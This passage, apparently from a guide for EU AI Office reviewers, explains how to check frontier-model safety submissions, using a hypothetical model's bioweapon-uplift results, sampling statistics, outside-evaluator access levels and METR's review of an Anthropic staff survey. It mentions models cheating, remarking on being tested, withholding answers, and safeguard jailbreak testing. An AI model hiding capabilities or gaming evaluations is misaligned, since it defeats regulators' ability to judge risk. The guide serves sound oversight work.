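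> **Model M, versions 1.0 and 1.1: help with dangerous biological work.** In this scenario, a person with written instructions but little laboratory skill asks M why an experiment has failed. The tests cover two steps of the scenario: whether M can name the cause, and whether its safeguards let the person ask. With safeguards off, version 1.0 named the cause of 83 of 100 failed experiments, and of 90 with a search tool and better prompts (95% interval 83% to 94%). Version 1.1, fine-tuned on laboratory records, named 94. Biologists with internet search averaged 74%. Both versions exceed the threshold of 80, so the developer does not claim that M lacks the capability. With safeguards on, version 1.0 answered 31 questions correctly and five incorrectly, and refused 64. Biologists have not yet checked whether the 36 questions it answered were harmless. Skilled attackers have not tested the safeguards,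 and nobody has tested version 1.1 with safeguards on. The graders ignored M's remedies, and no novice has used M in a laboratory. A 2026 trial found that older models probably gave novices modest help, but the developer does not lower its risk estimate based on that trial, because M is newer. The severity is catastrophic, with possibly thousands of deaths. If only vetted laboratories can use version 1.0, the likelihood that M contributes to an attack in the next year is very low (under 1 in 1,000, with low confidence). The developer gives no estimate for open access, because the attack tests are missing. It will therefore offer version 1.0 only to vetted laboratories, without fine-tuning, and hold back version 1.1. It will allow open access to version 1.0 only if biologists judge the 36 answered questions harmless, and outside testers with 20 working days get correct answers to no more than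 three of the 64 refused questions. The developer will withdraw this conclusion if anyone publishes a reliable jailbreak, steals the weights or uses a vetted account for harm, or if M gains the ability to read photographs of experiments.

A reviewer might challenge specific parts of this page by asking why three successful attacks would be tolerable but four would not, how the developer vets its customers, or how it arrived at "under 1 in 1,000". She would also need similar pages for M's other risks, because Measure 4.1 requires the developer to judge each identified risk and the overall risk.

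A poor assessment could use the same evidence:

> M scored 83 on a demanding biology test, comparable to human experts' scores. With its safeguards on, M scored 31, far below the threshold of 80. A large randomised trial found no significant difference between novices with and without AI models. The developer therefore considers the risk acceptable.

Each of the first three sentences is defensible on its own. But the threshold applies to what M can do without safeguards, so by comparing the 31 with it, the developer treats 64 refusals as lack of knowledge. The developer also leaves out the 90 and the 94, and presents an inconclusive trial of older models as evidence that M is safe. The assessment describes no attacker and doesn't estimate severity or likelihood. It also doesn't say what evidence would change its conclusion, so a jailbreak published the next day would not contradict anything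 in it.

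## Reviewing a submission

Model M's developer can deliver its Model Report on the day M goes on sale, so a reviewer at the AI Office has to decide quickly which claims to check. She should start with the checks that take the least effort, because a missing result or a mismatched version can make the later ones pointless.

### The procedure in order

The reviewer first checks that the submission is complete. She compares it with the Code's list of contents to find missing sections. This won't reveal missing tests, so she also lists every evaluation the developer has mentioned in its Safety and Security Framework, registered plan, earlier reports and public statements. The submission should give a result for each one or explain why there is none.

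Next, she matches each result to a version of the model. Of M's four results, only the 31 describes the version on sale. Outside evaluators' results need the same check. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model may change considerably while outsiders are still testing it. If she has an account, she can also ask M ten of the 64 questions it refused. If it answers most of them, the developer probably tested different safeguards from the ones customers get.

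Then she reads samples of the raw outputs, preferably before the developer's justification, so that the justification doesn't influence what she notices. She looks for refusals, unfinished answers, cheating, remarks about being tested, and scores she disagrees with. The UK government's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires people who build tests of AI agents to check logs by hand for technical errors that could make a model underperform, and to show that a person or a leading model can complete at least one of the tasks. A reviewer can ask for the same evidence, since a model's failure at an impossible task doesn't measure its ability.

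She then recomputes the figures the conclusion depends on, which usually needs only a spreadsheet. M's 31 right answers, five wrong answers and 64 refusals should add up to 100, and they do. The experts' average of 74% should correspond to a whole number of their 300 answers, and it does (222). A score of 83.4% on 100 questions, with one attempt at each and no partial credit, would be impossible, so she would suspect an unreported exclusion or a typo.

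She now looks for the claim that has little evidence behind it and would most damage the argument if it were false. The developer's case for M depends on offering it only to vetted laboratories, but the assessment doesn't describe the vetting. The score of 90 matters less, because the developer already concedes that M has the capability and its case would be the same if the true figure were 85 or 95. Examining the vetting procedure would therefore be much more useful than re-marking answers.

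Finally, the reviewer accepts the submission, asks for more information or retests the model. She can accept it if the conclusion would hold despite any error she thinks plausible. She should ask for more information if the developer probably has documents that would settle the question, and retest the model if only new data would settle it. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may discuss internal testing and safeguards with a developer before requesting access to its model. M's developer could explain its vetting in such a discussion. The reviewer could also ask for the 36 questions that M answered with safeguards on, so that a biologist can judge whether they were harmless.

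Before a retest, the reviewer should decide how large a difference from the developer's score would matter. Suppose she asked M 100 new questions under the conditions that produced the developer's score of 90, and it got 80 right. The 95% interval for the difference would run from about zero to 20 points, so even a ten-point drop would be weak evidence that the developer's score was too high.

### Common faults

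| Fault | How it shows | What to request |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals scored as inability | A low score with safeguards on; refusals among the answers marked wrong | Separate counts of right, wrong and refused answers; a run without safeguards |
| Threshold set after the results | No dated record of the threshold; wording that differs from an earlier framework | The dated plan and every earlier version of the threshold |
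| Selective reporting | A test appears in the plan or an earlier report but has no result | A list of all evaluations started, with their results |
| Missing elicitation details | A single prompt, no log, or a score that was still rising | The log, the staff time spent and scores at several computing budgets |
| Unexplained exclusions | Totals that do not add up; 95 questions where the plan had 100 | The excluded transcripts, the rule for excluding them and the score with them included |
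| Wrong version | Dates, filters or hashes that do not match the released model | A list of changes and a comparison on the same questions |
| Technical failures scored as inability | Error messages or very short runs in the logs | A count of errors and a repeat of the affected runs |
| Missing answers counted as "no" | Fewer survey answers than participants | The original questions and each person's answers |
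| "No significant difference" read as "no effect" | A small study with a wide interval or none | The largest effect the study could have missed |

Refusals can be hard to recognise. M might tell the user to consult a specialist either because it can't identify why the experiment failed or because it is withholding the explanation. Charnock and colleagues note that access to a model's written reasoning can help evaluators distinguish refusals from limits in capability. A reviewer might find the correct cause in M's reasoning, before the vague answer.

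A developer may have good reasons to change a threshold. If M's developer had raised its threshold from 80 to 95 after seeing the result of 90, the reviewer could apply both thresholds and ask what new evidence justified the change. Most of the other faults can also have innocent causes, so the reviewer should ask for the missing material before accusing anyone of hiding it.

### What five random samples can reveal

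The formula for at least one success in several attempts also applies to the Code's minimum of five random samples per evaluation. If a share *f* of the transcripts is faulty, the chance that *n* random samples include at least one faulty transcript is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n.$$

| Share of transcripts that are faulty | Chance that five samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
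| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 25% | 76% | 11 |
| 50% | 97% | 5 |

If 10% of transcripts are faulty, a reviewer with five samples will usually see no faulty ones. Even if all five look fine, up to about 45% of the transcripts could be faulty, by the same one-sided 95% bound used for safeguard tests. Five samples are enough to show her what the test was like and to catch a fault that affects most runs, but little more.

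The formula assumes a very large number of transcripts. M has only 100 answers, so the odds of finding a fault are slightly better. If ten were faulty, five samples would include at least one about 42% of the time, and 25 samples would be enough for a 95% chance. But the reviewer also has to recognise a fault when she reads it. If she notices only half of them, a 10% fault rate is as hard to detect as a 5% rate, and in a large set she needs 59 samples for the same 95% chance.

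She can find more problems by choosing which answers to sample. Refusals and technical failures lower a score, so they appear among the answers marked wrong, while cheating and leaked answers appear among those marked right. Suppose ten of the 17 answers that M got wrong in its first test were technical failures. Five samples drawn from those 17 would include at least one more than 99% of the time. She can also pool samples from tests that share a harness. If the harness spoils 10% of runs in each of ten evaluations, five samples from each, 50 in total, would include a spoiled run more than 99% of the time.

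A reviewer should use the AI Office's right to ask for a larger random sample when a fault in the evaluation could change the developer's conclusion, for example because the score is close to a threshold. She should also use it if the figures don't add up or if any of the first five samples is faulty. One faulty sample in five is compatible with a true fault rate of about 4% to 62%, so it is a reason to read more samples but not yet to reject the result.

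A reviewer who requests transcripts should specify how many she wants and from which group. Ideally, she picks the transcripts herself, by number, because otherwise she has to trust that the developer drew them at random. If the evaluation hardly affects the conclusion, she can skip it and spend the time elsewhere.

### What outside evaluators add

Outside evaluators can do some of this checking before the regulator sees the submission. The Frontier Model Forum describes three uses for them: confirming a developer's claims, adding independent methods, and supplying expertise that the developer lacks. For M, outsiders could re-mark the 100 answers, write new questions, or attack the safeguards. Attacking the safeguards would help most, because M's developer has no tests of that kind.

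What outsiders can find depends on their access. Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels in January 2026:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Evaluators send inputs and read outputs, including written reasoning, and can test versions without safeguards | System prompt, tools, topics in the training data, details of safeguards, and brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
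| AL2, "grey-box" | They can also fine-tune the model, change how it picks words, and see its word probabilities and the filters' responses | Also the methods behind internal results and the settings of the deployed model | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, "white-box" | They can also inspect and change the model's internal states and examine the filters directly | Also full internal reports, transcripts and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

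Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large gains in capability, and AL3 for the largest gains or when the release decision depends on the results. With AL2, an evaluator could fine-tune M to check whether it was hiding an ability. On a multiple-choice test, she could also read the probability M gives each option instead of asking the same question many times.

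The Code calls for "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match their three access levels to these terms, but acknowledge that the Code can be read differently and that they had only public information about current practice. They think developers could already provide AL2 safely. Deeper access increases the risk that someone steals the model or leaks a way around its safeguards, although developers can reduce this risk by keeping the model on their own servers.

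Some outside tests have fallen short even of AL1. External evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. A report that outsiders "found no dangerous capability" after a week is therefore weak evidence. Extra documents don't help much if the evaluators don't have time to read them.

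### Independence, payment and publication

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for such work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites its first version, updated in December 2025. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, explains how it applies the standard's main requirements:

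- It asks for the version closest to release and one without safeguards, and says publicly if its access was inadequate.
- It discloses any funding, and never accepts funding that depends on the results.
- It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the wording of its public reports.
- It describes its tests, settings and results in enough detail for readers to interpret them.
- It lets developers identify confidential business information for removal, but not hide unfavourable results, and says whether any removal materially affects its conclusions.

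SecureBio says it withholds some of its test questions to check for leaks. A regulator who needs to rely on this should ask for the contract, because SecureBio is describing its own conduct. AEF-1 sets conditions for the evaluator's work, but an evaluator can meet them all and still run a poor test.

Paying evaluators is a problem because the developer is often the obvious customer. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies have given it access and tokens. Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, published a proposal for AI companies to pay into a common fund, on the grounds that charitable money is unpredictable and too scarce. An evaluator paid from this fund would no longer depend on the company it was testing, although it would still depend on the industry.

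The AI Office can also appoint its own experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the European Commission to consider any contracts an expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. These contracts don't automatically disqualify anyone. If they did, the Commission might lose many of the people with the most experience of testing unreleased models. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) proposed an EU taskforce to vet evaluators and audit their methods. The Commission has since invited experts to a workshop on the qualifications evaluators should have.

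### METR and Anthropic's staff survey

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is a good example of an outside evaluator qualifying a developer's conclusion. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy to settle the question, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

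The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so 16 people who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as 16 who thought it was zero.

Five participants at first gave a different answer. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold", but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR said it would be more accurate to report that 15 participants put the chance below 50%, some only after the follow-up, and that one gave no direct answer.

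METR also objected that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. It objected too that the survey described the capabilities in question as ones "we don't expect to see". Finally, METR pointed out that AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it, for instance by running every experiment while people chose the direction.

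METR gave Anthropic's main claims separate grades for the quality of the reasoning, the clarity of the evidence, and whether METR agreed. It found significant problems with the reasoning behind the main conclusion but agreed with the conclusion. METR (2026) says it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 was automating research in a dangerous field. A regulator reviewing the report at release would not have had those months of experience and should have asked for more evidence.

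The review took about nine weeks, from early March to early May. METR expected Anthropic to correct the description of the survey, so it published both its original review and an updated version that took the expected correction into account. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing. It had also allowed METR to say publicly that the review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let developers remove only sensitive information.

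### Whether regulators can re-analyse results

The Commission can legally obtain more access to a model than AL3. Under the implementing regulation, it may request access to the model's weights and the computers that run it, as well as any access the developer's own employees have. It may also require the developer to switch off logging of the Commission's tests, so that the developer can't learn the questions and prepare for them.

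The AI Office has far fewer people than it needs to use these powers on every submission. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the Office had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Virkkunen said the safety unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. M's reviewer would need a biologist's help, and the Office might have to look elsewhere for it.

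In July 2026, Fortune reported that the EU AI Office was adding 38 people. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain found the projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Money for new posts may not be enough, because the Office has had trouble filling them. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that when the Office had just over 125 staff, it still had not hired a head of its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser.

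By a rough calculation, the Office could check short answers routinely but would have to choose which agent logs to read. Suppose ten companies each file four reports a year, with 30 evaluations in each report, and reviewers read 29 transcripts from every evaluation, or 34,800 in total. Checking them would occupy about four people full-time if each were a short answer that took ten minutes, but more than 40, about the whole safety team, if each were an agent's log that took two hours.

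Software would help with the simpler checks. If developers had to submit logs in one standard format, a reviewer could count refusals, errors and exclusions across thousands of runs with a single program. She could also use a language model to search for cheating, as long as she read some of the transcripts the model did not flag to check for cases it missed.

### Whether reviewers will defer to the developer

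A reviewer with little time may accept a developer's account because it is the only complete explanation she has. METR's experience suggests that even a careful reader runs this risk. METR could find flaws in the survey by reading the questions, but it needed evidence from outside Anthropic's report to decide whether the conclusion was right. A regulator without her own tests would have to trust the developer or keep asking for more information.

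Reviewers have to take some claims on trust because nobody can re-analyse everything. The AI Office can limit this by running a few tests on the claims that matter most and by having a second reviewer argue against acceptance. It can also record whether each important claim was checked by its staff, checked by an outsider, or taken on trust. For M, the reviewer might record that she recalculated the scores, that nobody had tested the safeguards by attacking them, and that she took the developer's account of how it vets laboratories on trust.
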